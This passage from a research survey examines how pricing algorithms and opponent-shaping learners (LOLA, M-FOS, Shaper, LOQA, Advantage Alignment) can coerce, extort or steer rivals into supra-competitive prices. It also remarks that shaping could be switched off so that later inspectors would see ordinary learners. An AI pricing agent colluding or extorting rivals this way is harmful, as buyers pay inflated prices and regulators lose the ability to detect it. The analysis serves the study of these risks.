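Under logit demand, exploitation did more harm than adversarial collusion. The market is the one Calvano and colleagues used, with costs shifted to zero, so the profit gain index Δ applies. Δ was about 28 percent with two Q-learners, well below the 85 percent in the original experiments. It was also 28 percent under adversarial collusion, but 64 percent under exploitation. The exploiting attacker kept the Q-learner's price high and charged less itself, which produced more total profit than the equal split that adversarial collusion requires. In another version, where the attacker had to keep the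 Q-learner's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level, the attacker still earned 0.360 and the Q-learner earned 0.242.

In all these attacks, the Q-learner has stopped learning, so the attacker anticipates the reactions of a fixed policy and not a rival's learning updates. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead manipulate the data that a still-learning rival learns from, so that the rival learns to set high prices. This would be opponent shaping, but they did not test it.

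A sophisticated agent can also raise prices against a simple rule that doesn't learn. In 2011, one Amazon seller's software always charged about 1.27 times another seller's price for a book about flies, and the price rose above $23 million. A competitor who recognised such a rule could have used it to raise both sellers' prices as high as buyers would accept.

The mapping gets harder as the market grows, because each additional seller multiplies the number of points in the network by 25. Adding a second Q-learner raises the number from 625 to 15,625. The attack still worked with three sellers under logit demand, where the attacker earned 0.277 and its two competitors earned 0.132 and 0.167, but Rocher and colleagues expect that larger markets would require different methods.

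### Faster prices and a rival that looks only at today

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers' price updates range from once a week to several times an hour. In a draft of the paper, they report that retailers with daily and weekly pricing charged about 10 and 30 percent more, respectively, than the fastest retailer. Slow retailers may differ from fast ones in other ways, but the pattern fits Brown and MacKay's model, in which a slower firm raises its price because it knows that the faster firm will respond.

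*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) adds commitment to this model. Firm B sets a price at the start of each period to maximise its profit for that period only. Ordinary tacit collusion is therefore impossible, because B has no reason to forgo a profitable price cut today for the sake of future profits. Firm A uses an algorithm that can respond to B's price before the period ends. A seldom reprograms the algorithm, and B knows how it will respond.

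In their numerical example, neither firm has costs, and each sells 1 − ¾*p* + ½*p′* units, where *p* is its own price and *p′* is its rival's. The table shows the extreme cases, in which A responds either instantly or never and is either fully committed or not committed at all.

| What A's algorithm provides | Price A | Price B | Profit A | Profit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
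| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Either advantage alone produces ordinary price leadership, with A leading in one case and B in the other. With both advantages, A's algorithm charges 1.93 as long as B charges 2.15. If B charges any other price, A's algorithm immediately switches to the price that is most profitable for A. B earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and would earn the same at 1.14, its best alternative, so it has no reason to change its price.

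A needs speed to make this threat work within a single period. It also needs commitment, because when B charges 2.15, A could earn 1.43 instead of 1.21 by cutting its own price to about 1.38. B would then have no reason to keep its price so high.

Brown and MacKay call this coercion because A imposes high prices on a rival that barely gains from them. It can be worse for buyers than a cartel that maximises joint profit. If A is fully committed, its response needs to cover only about half of each period for A to earn more than its share of the cartel's profit. Additional rivals weaken the effect only gradually. With instant responses and full commitment, prices are still 18 percent above the competitive level when A faces ten slower firms.

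### Coercing a gradient learner

B has to understand A's threat in this version, but not in an extension where it sees only its own prices and profits. There, B estimates from its last two prices whether a higher or lower price would earn more, and moves in that direction. Two sellers that both learned this way and set prices simultaneously would end up at the competitive price of 1.

A now uses a simpler rule, charging a fixed fraction of B's price. If A responds instantly, the best fraction in the example is about 92 percent. If A's price stayed fixed, B would lose 0.75 units of sales by raising its own price by 1. But under this rule A's price would rise by 0.92, so B would regain 0.46 units and lose only 0.29 overall. B would therefore greatly underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price. Light and Wang's sellers made a similar error because their price experiments coincided,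 but here A causes the error deliberately.

B's price climbs to 1.73 and A's to 1.60. A earns 1.07 and B earns 0.87, both more than under competition. Brown and MacKay also simulated a case in which A responded more slowly, over 70 percent of each period, and found that prices settled within about 20 periods. With random changes in demand, prices still settled at the same level on average.

A keeps its rule fixed and does not try to influence how fast B learns. It chooses that rule by working out where B's learning will end, the same kind of anticipation a Stackelberg leader uses. LOLA would instead calculate how A's policy affects B's next learning step.

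### Learning, commitment and a rival that adapts

The results can be compared using the profit gain Δ. The baseline in each case is the same market without the more sophisticated seller.

| Policy of the sophisticated seller | Rival | Must the rival be learning? | Baseline gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed distribution of prices | No-regret learner | Yes | About 0% | 74% |
| Best repeating sequence, logit demand | Frozen Q-learner | No, it must have stopped | 28% | 64% |
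| Target price backed by a threat | Informed firm, short-run profit only | No | 0% | 94% |
| Fixed fraction of the rival's price | Gradient learner | Yes | 0% | 87% |

In half of these results the rival isn't learning, so a single sophisticated seller can raise prices without anticipating how anyone will update. More of the results involve a seller that is committed to a strategy. Brown and MacKay's firm commits to a rule that it would profit from breaking in the short run. In the attacks of Rocher and colleagues, the committed seller is the frozen Q-learner, and the attacker finds the best response to it.

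In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the optimiser does not need to formally commit to its policy, because against a learner with no swap regret, no other policy would earn noticeably higher average profits over a very long horizon. But a firm that cares mainly about the next few weeks might prefer to undercut a slow learner now and accept lower prices later.

Once a rival notices what is happening, its options depend on how it is losing out. The no-regret learner has little reason to change its strategy, since it earns half of the total profit and already responds as well as it can to the optimiser's prices. The informed firm in Brown and MacKay's model also has no better price to charge, and this remains an equilibrium if it cares about future profits. It could, however, buy software that reprices as quickly as A's, and prices in the example would then drop to at most 1.14 and 1.05.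 Brown and MacKay mention such an arms race but do not model it.

An exploited Q-learner has the most to gain from changing its algorithm. Rocher and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the Q-learner retrained against the attacker and the attacker then mapped the new rule. They found that retraining can restore competition, but not reliably. In the market of Tesauro and Kephart, both sellers' profits were zero from the third round on. In Klein's market, the two sides took turns winning, and the attacker's profit after a successful attack fell from 0.24 to 0.08. In the logit market, joint profit fell from 0.59 to 0.31 halfway through but had risen to 0.65 after the last round.

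Each retrained Q-learner optimised against the attacker's current policy, as if the attacker would not respond. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) analyses sellers who look further ahead. Each seller's algorithm sets its price as a function of the other's, and the algorithms respond to each other almost instantly. At random intervals, one seller can replace its algorithm. The seller first tries a few prices to learn how its rival's algorithm responds.

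Suppose there are only two prices, and seller A's algorithm always charges the competitive one. When seller B chooses its algorithm, it anticipates A's later response, so it does better with tit-for-tat than by always charging the competitive price too. B loses no profit for now, because tit-for-tat matches A's low price. When A can change its algorithm, it faces a rival that matches any price, so its best choice is to adopt tit-for-tat as well and start with the monopoly price. Lamba and Zhuk proved that, for standard demand functions, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome in this two-price market. With more prices, both sellers always earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to its share of monopoly profit or more.

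These conclusions depend on sellers responding quickly, reading a rival's algorithm easily and accurately, and using strategies that ignore most of the history of play. If sellers can use the full history, equilibria with conflict are also possible. Even so, the freedom to replace an algorithm need not protect buyers in the model, because a change can raise prices when the seller making it expects its rival to respond.

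Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether one firm can raise prices alone. In the German petrol study, margins in markets with two or three stations increased only when every station adopted pricing software. If a single fast station could coerce its neighbours, margins should have risen after the first adoption. Byrne and colleagues studied a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer observe and react quickly to rivals' prices. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues found that such differences in speed raise prices.

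## What happens when every agent anticipates the others

A seller that profits by steering a simpler rival gives that rival a reason to buy better software. If every seller buys it, each will try to steer competitors that are trying to steer it. Two LOLA agents in this situation learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in the tandem game studied by Letcher and colleagues, both players lost.

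In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trace the cooperation to two pressures. An agent that shapes a naive learner comes to extort it. Two extorters do badly against each other, and each can gain by cooperating more. A population of naive learners and shaping agents creates both pressures.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can dictate how the two players share the gains from cooperation. This player, called an extorter, chooses a number χ that is at least 1, and its gain over mutual defection is then χ times its rival's, whatever the rival does.

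In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. One extortion strategy with a χ of 3 cooperates with probability 5/7 if the rival cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if the rival defected. A rival that cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds loses *q* and receives 2 × 5*q*/7, so it gains 3*q*/7 a round. The extorter gains 2*q* − 5*q*/7, or 9*q*/7, which is three times as much.

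| Rival's behaviour | Rival's average payoff | Extorter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Always cooperates | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The rival earns more the more it cooperates, so a naive learner drifts towards full cooperation even though the extorter takes three quarters of the total gain. When χ is 1, the players share the gain equally, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy.

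A naive learner never punishes an extorter, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) points out that an agent could, in principle, do so if it realised that the extorter can change its policy too. The agent would have to defect, giving up 0.43 a round, until the extorter offered better terms.

### How two extorters come to cooperate

In the setup used by Meulemans and colleagues, a shaping agent plays a long series of episodes against a naive learner, which updates its policy after every episode. The shaping agent maximises its total return over the whole series and updates its policy only at the end. It can therefore gain by giving up some return in early episodes if this teaches the naive learner to act in ways that raise the shaping agent's return later.

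The researchers began with a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could calculate all gradients exactly. Shaping agents that trained against naive learners became extorters, even if they started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula fitted 64 of the learned policies well but 64 random policies badly.

The researchers then had two trained extorters play each other. Two copies of the strategy above would eventually defect forever, since neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection. But an extorter rewards cooperation, so each agent can earn more by becoming more generous. Both policies became cooperative in the experiment.

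Shaping agents trained in groups learned to cooperate with each other when the group also contained naive learners. Groups of only shaping agents stayed in mutual defection, partly for a technical reason. A shaping agent does not update during a series, so another shaping agent has no learning to influence, and its gradient reduces to that of a naive learner. When naive learners are present, shaping agents benefit from rewarding cooperation, and once they have learned to reward it, they have a reason to cooperate with each other.

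If this carries over to markets, competitors with simple software would make collusion between sophisticated sellers more likely. The simple competitors need not be in the same market, because a software supplier could train its product against a simulated mixture of naive and shaping sellers, then sell it to both firms in a duopoly.

### Looking too far ahead

LOLA pairs cooperate without any naive learners around them, which seems to contradict the result for groups of shaping agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the rival's current policy and takes one or more learning steps. After a few steps, the simulated rival still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to extort. The rival's predicted learning and its current policy therefore both influence what the agent learns.

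After many look-ahead steps, the imagined rival differs greatly from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. In experiments with look-aheads of 1 to 20 steps, LOLA agents cooperated when the look-ahead was short and did badly when it was long. A 20-step policy extorted a new naive learner that trained against it, so the agents with long look-aheads had not simply learned to defect. Mixing the ordinary gradient back into the update improved results for long look-aheads.

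Stackelberg learning amounts to a very long look-ahead. If sellers can react to past prices, two that each treat the other as a follower may therefore collude less readily than two LOLA sellers. If they can only post a price, as in the linear pricing example, they collude more readily than LOLA sellers.

### Shaping agents with neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a method that estimates the shaping gradient from sampled play, without the rival's parameters. They tested it on agents with recurrent neural networks that take the history of play as input. Each series had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. In the mixed groups, three quarters of a shaping agent's opponents were naive.

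The results matched the exact calculations. Shaping agents got naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series, when they had little future cooperation left to lose. Shaping agents cooperated with each other only if they had trained in a mixed group. They had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from the moves alone.

The researchers also used a game in which two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Either agent can briefly freeze the other. Shaping agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning and freeze less, though the naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. Two shaping agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with other methods did.

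### Which equilibrium the agents reach

In a game with several equilibria, the outcome depends on where the agents' policies start and how learning changes them. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* examines whether anticipation enlarges the basin of a chosen equilibrium.

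It analyses Meta-MAPG, an algorithm in which each agent accounts for its own future updates as well as its rival's. Suppose agent 1 looks one step ahead. Its current policy then affects its return after both agents have updated in three ways:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{\delta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla^2_{\theta^1}V^1}_{\text{own-learning correction}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{peer-learning correction}}$$

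The first derivatives of V¹ here are evaluated after the updates. At a Nash equilibrium, agent 1's own gradient is zero, so the own-learning correction disappears. The peer-learning correction is LOLA's shaping term. It generally remains, as it did in the tandem game, because the rival's policy still affects V¹ at equilibrium.

The researchers tested both corrections in Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together gives the highest reward, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. The learners started from 441 combinations of probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0 percent of them, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 percent. Every starting point that usually led to the stag equilibrium under ordinary policy gradient also usually did so under Meta-MAPG.

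A separate experiment with 100 runs per method shows which correction is responsible:

| Method | Cooperative success, Stag Hunt | Cooperative success, repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning correction made no difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap between 32 and 37 percent is within the margin of error, but both figures differ from 8 percent by more than that margin. About two thirds of the runs with peer-learning still failed to reach cooperation, a much weaker result than LOLA pairs achieved with exact derivatives.

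The effect grew as the corrections got stronger. At the highest strength tested, 62.8 percent of starting points in Stag Hunt led to cooperation. Ordinary learners with equally large early updates stayed at about 27 percent, so larger updates alone do not explain the improvement.

### Switching the correction off

Agents that keep using the peer-learning correction settle slightly away from the equilibrium they were aiming for. To avoid this, *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* proposes a schedule called shape-then-cool. The agents use the full correction until they enter the desired basin, then reduce it to zero, either abruptly or gradually. Ordinary policy gradient then takes them to the equilibrium. The switch can happen at a preset time or when an observable measure, such as the cooperation rate, reaches a threshold.

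In 80 Stag Hunt runs of 2,000 steps, shape-then-cool succeeded in 42.5 percent, a constant correction in 41.25 percent and ordinary learning in 31.25 percent. Cooling therefore did not lower the success rate, although the constant correction had caused no visible harm either.

The theory guarantees convergence only if the agents have entered the basin before the switch. It also shows that the correction enlarges an equilibrium's basin only when it pushes agents towards that equilibrium. It did so in Stag Hunt but does not necessarily do so in other games.

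Neural networks gave much weaker results. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score, but one run out of 25 accounted for nearly all of it. None of the 25 runs with a preset switch learned to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the networks ended up defecting. Commercial pricing software that relies on large networks resembles these experiments more than it resembles Stag Hunt.

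### From dilemmas to collusion

These learning rules do not distinguish benign equilibria from harmful ones. In the basin experiments, the researchers chose which equilibrium counted as a success, and each agent only tried to increase its own return. When the agents are sellers, the collusive equilibrium gives them the highest payoffs.

A collusive equilibrium exists only if sellers can react to past prices. Nisan and Zerah note that the one-shot pricing game with logit demand has a unique Nash equilibrium, so sellers that can't react to past prices have no collusive equilibrium to converge to. Shaping can still raise their prices, but only while it continues. If the two LOLA sellers in the linear pricing example switched off the correction, their prices would drift back from 0.727 to the Nash price of 0.667.

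Sellers with memory and enough patience face the same kind of choice between equilibria as players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If shaping led them into the basin of attraction of a collusive equilibrium, they could then stop shaping and keep the high price, and anyone who inspected the software afterwards would find two ordinary learners.

The convergence guarantee doesn't quite cover this case. It holds only if learning corrects every small departure from the equilibrium, including changes to how a seller would respond to a price cut. If nobody ever cuts prices, a seller loses nothing when its response becomes milder, so learning doesn't correct the change. The threats that support the high price could therefore weaken after the switch. Occasional price experiments would counteract this by letting sellers carry out their threats.

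Extortion also carries over to pricing. Consider a two-price version of the market of Calvano and colleagues, where each firm charges either 1.47 or 1.92. Under Press and Dyson's formula with a χ of 3, the extorter charges 1.92 with probability 0.58 if both firms charged 1.92 in the previous round, with probability 0.85 if only its rival did, and never if its rival charged 1.47. The rival's best response is to charge 1.92 every time.

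| | Extorter's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Extortion | 0.348 | 0.265 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

The profit gain Δ under extortion is about 73 percent. Buyers face one seller that always charges the monopoly price and another that charges it two thirds of the time, so it matters little to them that one seller is exploiting the other. The exploited seller still earns more than it would under competition.

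### Where markets are harder

**More sellers.** The steering effect weakens quickly as sellers are added. In the linear pricing example, suppose each seller's demand responds to the average price of its rivals. A seller then has less influence on each rival, and each rival matters less to it. These two effects multiply, so although there are more rivals to steer, the shaping term is divided by the number of rivals. With *b* and η at 0.5, LOLA sellers end up as follows:

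| Sellers | Price | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.727 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.696 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.686 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.681 | 8% |

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, found a similar decline in experiments with three to five players in four games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. A single shaping agent usually raised the total payoff of small groups, but its advantage over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shaping agents, because a larger number exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited, adding shaping agents didn't help.

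Price competition can be even more demanding than those games. Collusion requires every seller to take part if products are identical, but it can survive among only some sellers if products differ.

Collusion between learners that do not anticipate each other also weakens as the number of sellers grows. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) studied UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours prices whose payoffs are still uncertain. In markets with ten sellers, prices rose above the competitive level only if most sellers used UCB. But the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues kept two thirds of their profit gain when the number of sellers rose from two to four, while the LOLA sellers in the table keep only a third of theirs. This comparison may be unfair to LOLA, because only the Q-learners could react to past prices.

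Sellers can still collude when demand fluctuates, if they can see the fluctuations. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learners facing visible shocks earned 65 to 90 percent of the best collusive profit across a wide range of settings. A shaping agent has a harder task, because it also has to detect how its own prices changed what a rival learned. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when a rival learns from a large batch of games, any one action has only a tiny effect on the rival's update. The shaping method COALA-PG adds up these effects across the whole batch. An older method gave them too little weight, and the agents it trained ended up defecting. A competitor that retrains on thousands of sales would pose the same problem, and random demand would add to the difficulty.

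An agent loses the benefit of shaping a particular rival if that rival leaves the market or replaces its software. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested how much lasting relationships matter, using the market of Calvano and colleagues. The agents set prices by Q-learning. Some always faced the same rival, while others got a randomly chosen rival at the end of each episode.

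Keeping the same rival raised the average profit gain by 27 percentage points (confidence interval 20 to 35), and the effect was positive in all twenty comparisons. In a follow-up with simpler agents, one permanent rival raised the gain by 23 points, but having about three raised it by only 5, which was not distinguishable from zero. Prices rose even when sellers could not see their rivals' prices and so could not punish a price cut. A test of shaping agents would therefore need to let every kind of learner keep its rivals for the same length of time.

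An entrant would also disrupt existing coordination, as new partners did for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes that those Q-learners took tens of thousands of periods to recover and lost real profits in the meantime. With hourly pricing, that is more than a year. If a shaping agent could get an entrant to coordinate within weeks, anticipation would give it a clear advantage over Q-learning.

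A policy with one round of memory is defined by five probabilities in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but by more than 3,000 in a pricing game with 15 prices. A shaping agent has to work out how its behaviour affects the rival's learning of all these probabilities, and the weak results with neural networks suggest that this will not be easy. More prices also create more equilibria between competition and monopoly, so agents that learn to price above the competitive level may still settle well below the monopoly price.

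### Direct tests in markets

Nobody appears to have published a test in which opponent-shaping learners compete with each other by setting prices or quantities. The claim that anticipation makes collusion between them more likely is an inference from social dilemmas and from markets simple enough to solve by hand. The quantity-setting simulation in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* comes close, but only one of its two sellers anticipated the other.

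The closest direct test is *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2022), which studies bidders who repeatedly compete for the same kind of item, as advertisers do. The seller also learns, using a neural network that estimates from past bids what bidders are willing to pay and adjusts the auction rules to maximise revenue.

In the standard example, two bidders each have a value for the item that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In any single auction, a bidder does best by bidding its true value *v*. If both do so, the seller learns to refuse bids below ½. On average, each bidder then earns 1/12 and the seller earns 5/12.

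Over many auctions, however, the seller learns what to expect from the bids. Hu and colleagues proved that if bidders take this into account, there is an equilibrium in which both bid (*v* + 1)/4. The seller then learns to accept every bid, and each bidder's average profit doubles to 1/6. The seller's revenue falls to 1/3, the same as in an ordinary auction without a minimum price, so the bidders have undone the seller's attempt to exploit its market power.

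Hu and colleagues adapted methods from the LOLA family into a learning algorithm for such bidders. It predicts how the seller's rules and the other bidders' strategies will change, and updates the bidder's strategy accordingly. They proved that it finds a best response to opponents with fixed strategies and converges to equilibrium when every bidder uses it. In their experiments, where bidders could not bid above their value, it was the only algorithm tested that reliably reached the target equilibrium when all bidders used the same algorithm. It also earned more than the alternatives against bidders with fixed or changing strategies.

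This study is good evidence that anticipating a learner's updates can be profitable in a market. But the bidders benefit by influencing the seller, and the equilibrium doesn't require either bidder to hold back for the other's sake. The study therefore doesn't show whether competitors who shape each other would learn to collude.

Other auction studies do not include bidders that anticipate how their rivals will learn. In *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets* (2019), a bidder that modelled only its rivals' current strategies won 58.2 percent of auctions, against 34.5 percent for a learner without an explicit model. Winning more auctions is weak evidence of whether prices were competitive.

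*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) models a public procurement auction as a prisoner's dilemma. Bidders choose between a fair price and an inflated one, and an inflated bid earns nothing unless everyone inflates. With four of the five learning algorithms tested, two identical bidders ended up both inflating their bids 3 to 16 percent of the time, and five bidders all did so 1 to 2 percent of the time. With the fifth algorithm, UCB, the rates were 58 percent for two bidders and 43 percent for five. UCB is deterministic, like the colluding bandits of Douglas and colleagues.

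None of these five algorithms models its opponents, so the study provides a low baseline for shaping agents. The market used by Calvano and colleagues would provide a high one. An experiment in that market could compare POLA agents that have one period of memory with LookAhead agents, naive learners and Q-learners that have the same memory and patience. It could then add a third seller or replace one agent halfway through.

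## Shaping a rival without seeing its parameters

Competing firms can see each other's prices but not each other's profits, learning rules or network weights. A developer who trains pricing software in a simulator, however, controls both sides of the market and can read all of this information. Once the software faces a real competitor, it has only the record of prices and its own sales. A method that requires a rival's hidden information only during training could still work between firms, provided the simulated rivals resemble the real ones.

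### A rival's learning as one long game

LOLA uses calculus to predict how a rival's learning will respond. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduces M-FOS, a method that learns this by trial and error. It treats the rival's learning process as one long game in which each move is an entire episode of the underlying game. The agent looks at how both players have been playing, chooses a policy for the next episode, and receives that episode's payoff as its reward. The rival then updates as it normally does.

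In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent learns to maximise its total reward over 100 such episodes. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so standard methods can solve it. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations and varies them again.

M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner, compared with −1.30 for a LOLA agent. The naive learner averaged −2.14, less than it would have earned by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its rival cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner's gradient steps were too small for it to find its best response in time.

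Foerster and colleagues had expected that methods without gradients might exploit LOLA. M-FOS did, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO, it ended up close to mutual cooperation with LOLA, at about −1 each.

Two M-FOS agents also reached tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01, but this required a special training schedule. Each agent first trained only against naive learners, which the schedule gradually replaced with the other M-FOS agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the two kinds of training as different algorithms, one that commonly learns to exploit naive learners and one that learns to reciprocate. Whether a seller using M-FOS will collude therefore also depends on its training partners.

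In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could read both players' policies, which is unrealistic for firms. In the Coin Game, it relied on past play instead, and pairs of M-FOS agents scored 20.6 while pairs of PPO learners scored 4.3. But the agent could still see both players' rewards, and a seller can't see its competitor's profits.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They distinguish two kinds of memory. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it to reward or punish recent moves. Context covers earlier episodes and shows how the rival has been changing. M-FOS uses a separate network for each, whereas their method, Shaper, uses one recurrent network that keeps its memory while the rival updates and clears it only at the end of the series of episodes. In use, Shaper needs only its own record of play.

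Shaper played against naive learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating takes a series of moves. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its rival 21.5, while naive learners without a shaper earned between 5.6 and 7.0. M-FOS earned 15.5 when trained with an evolutionary method, but only 7.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the Coin Game, an older method called the Good Shepherd scored slightly higher than Shaper, 5.4 to 4.6, even though it commits to one fixed policy and has no memory of earlier episodes. Khan and colleagues conclude that shaping an opponent in the Coin Game is too easy for the game to be a good test. The result also fits the evidence on pricing, where a seller could often raise prices by committing to a simple rule.

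Khan and colleagues point out that if a rival learns from many games at once and the shaping agent sees only one of them, the rival's update may have little to do with anything the agent observed. In their experiments, Shaper plays in all the games and averages its memory across them. A shop that competes with a national chain in one town cannot do this if the chain's software learns from sales everywhere.

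### Working through a rival's estimated values

A second group of methods needs neither the rival's learning rule nor the long series of episodes. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a rival tends to choose actions that are valuable to it. It models the rival as picking action *b* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to the exponential of Q²(s, b), the long-run value of that action to the rival. Agent 1's behaviour affects these values, so agent 1 can influence what its rival will do.

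Their agents learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they averaged 0.30 against each other, where full cooperation earns 0.35, and lost only 0.05 against an agent that always defects. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a short formula. It uses an agent's advantage, which is how much better a round turned out for that agent than its average in the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes an action more probable when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A¹ with

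$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and β measures how strongly the rival's choices follow its estimated values. The term in brackets is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with less weight on older ones. The last factor is the rival's advantage in the current round.

The formula follows from three steps:

- If an earlier round *k* went well for agent 1, it wants the rival to repeat what it did in that round.
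- The rival will do so more often if that move leads to higher payoffs for it later.
- Agent 1 should therefore favour actions that benefit the rival in later rounds. If round *k* went badly, it should favour actions that hurt the rival.

A seller that learns this way rewards and punishes its rival. Suppose βγ is 1 and a price cut today would leave the seller 0.05 below what it could expect and its rival 0.30 below. If the rival has been undercutting and the seller's past advantages add up to −0.2, the price cut scores −0.05 + (−0.2)(−0.30), or 0.01, so the seller learns to cut its price even though this costs it money. If past advantages add up to +0.2 instead, the price cut scores −0.11 and the seller learns to avoid it.

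The scheme works only if the sellers' software reacts to past prices. With accurate value estimates, past advantages average zero, and if neither seller's price depends on the past, the extra term averages zero too. Two sellers that each post a single price would then reach the competitive price, whereas LOLA sellers in the same position charge more.

Duque and colleagues proved that, under a condition on how the policies store their parameters, LOLA's update has a similar form that contains products of the two agents' advantages. Advantage Alignment takes much less computation because it needs no second derivatives, and it also works in larger environments. In one test, seven agents shared an orchard where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The agents saw only nearby pixels, and two of the seven were exploiters that didn't use the method. The best Advantage Alignment agent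 from ten training runs scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and the next best method scored 0.94.

Both methods need the rival's rewards in training, because they use them to estimate the rival's values. In a negotiation experiment, Duque and colleagues made public how much each agent valued each item, explaining that Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary PPO. A seller would instead have to estimate its competitor's profits. Once training stops, the policy needs only the record of play. It can still reward and punish a competitor that learns, but it would need those estimates again to resume its own learning.

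The results may also be fragile. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports attempts to replicate both methods in the prisoner's dilemma. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with its published settings, and Advantage Alignment in none of six. No code was available for the Advantage Alignment experiment, so the method had to be reconstructed, which may partly explain the failures.

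### Advantage Alignment among investors

The application closest to economics so far is a climate simulation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) models five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to hold. The spending benefits every company, but only the company that spends pays for it. With more than two players, the formula replaces A² with the sum of all the other players' advantages.

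In the original model, spending had so little effect on the climate that private and collective interests hardly conflicted. The researchers therefore made the climate respond 70 times more strongly to spending. Advantage Alignment agents then produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with a built-in preference for sustainable companies. The Advantage Alignment agents reached the same final climate risk with less spending because they spent mainly when the risk was rising and shared the cost.

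PPO agents trained directly to maximise everyone's total reward did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because it became hard to tell whose actions had produced the reward. Advantage Alignment still found a good solution with up to ten agents.

The researchers attribute this success to a lag early in training, when agents improve faster than their value estimates do. Rounds keep turning out better than expected, so past advantages add up to a positive number, and the formula adds part of the other agents' advantages to each agent's own. At one particular strength, this is the same as maximising the sum of everyone's rewards. That is worrying for markets, where the sum is the sellers' joint profit. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the sellers could have learned to respond to each other in ways that keep prices high.

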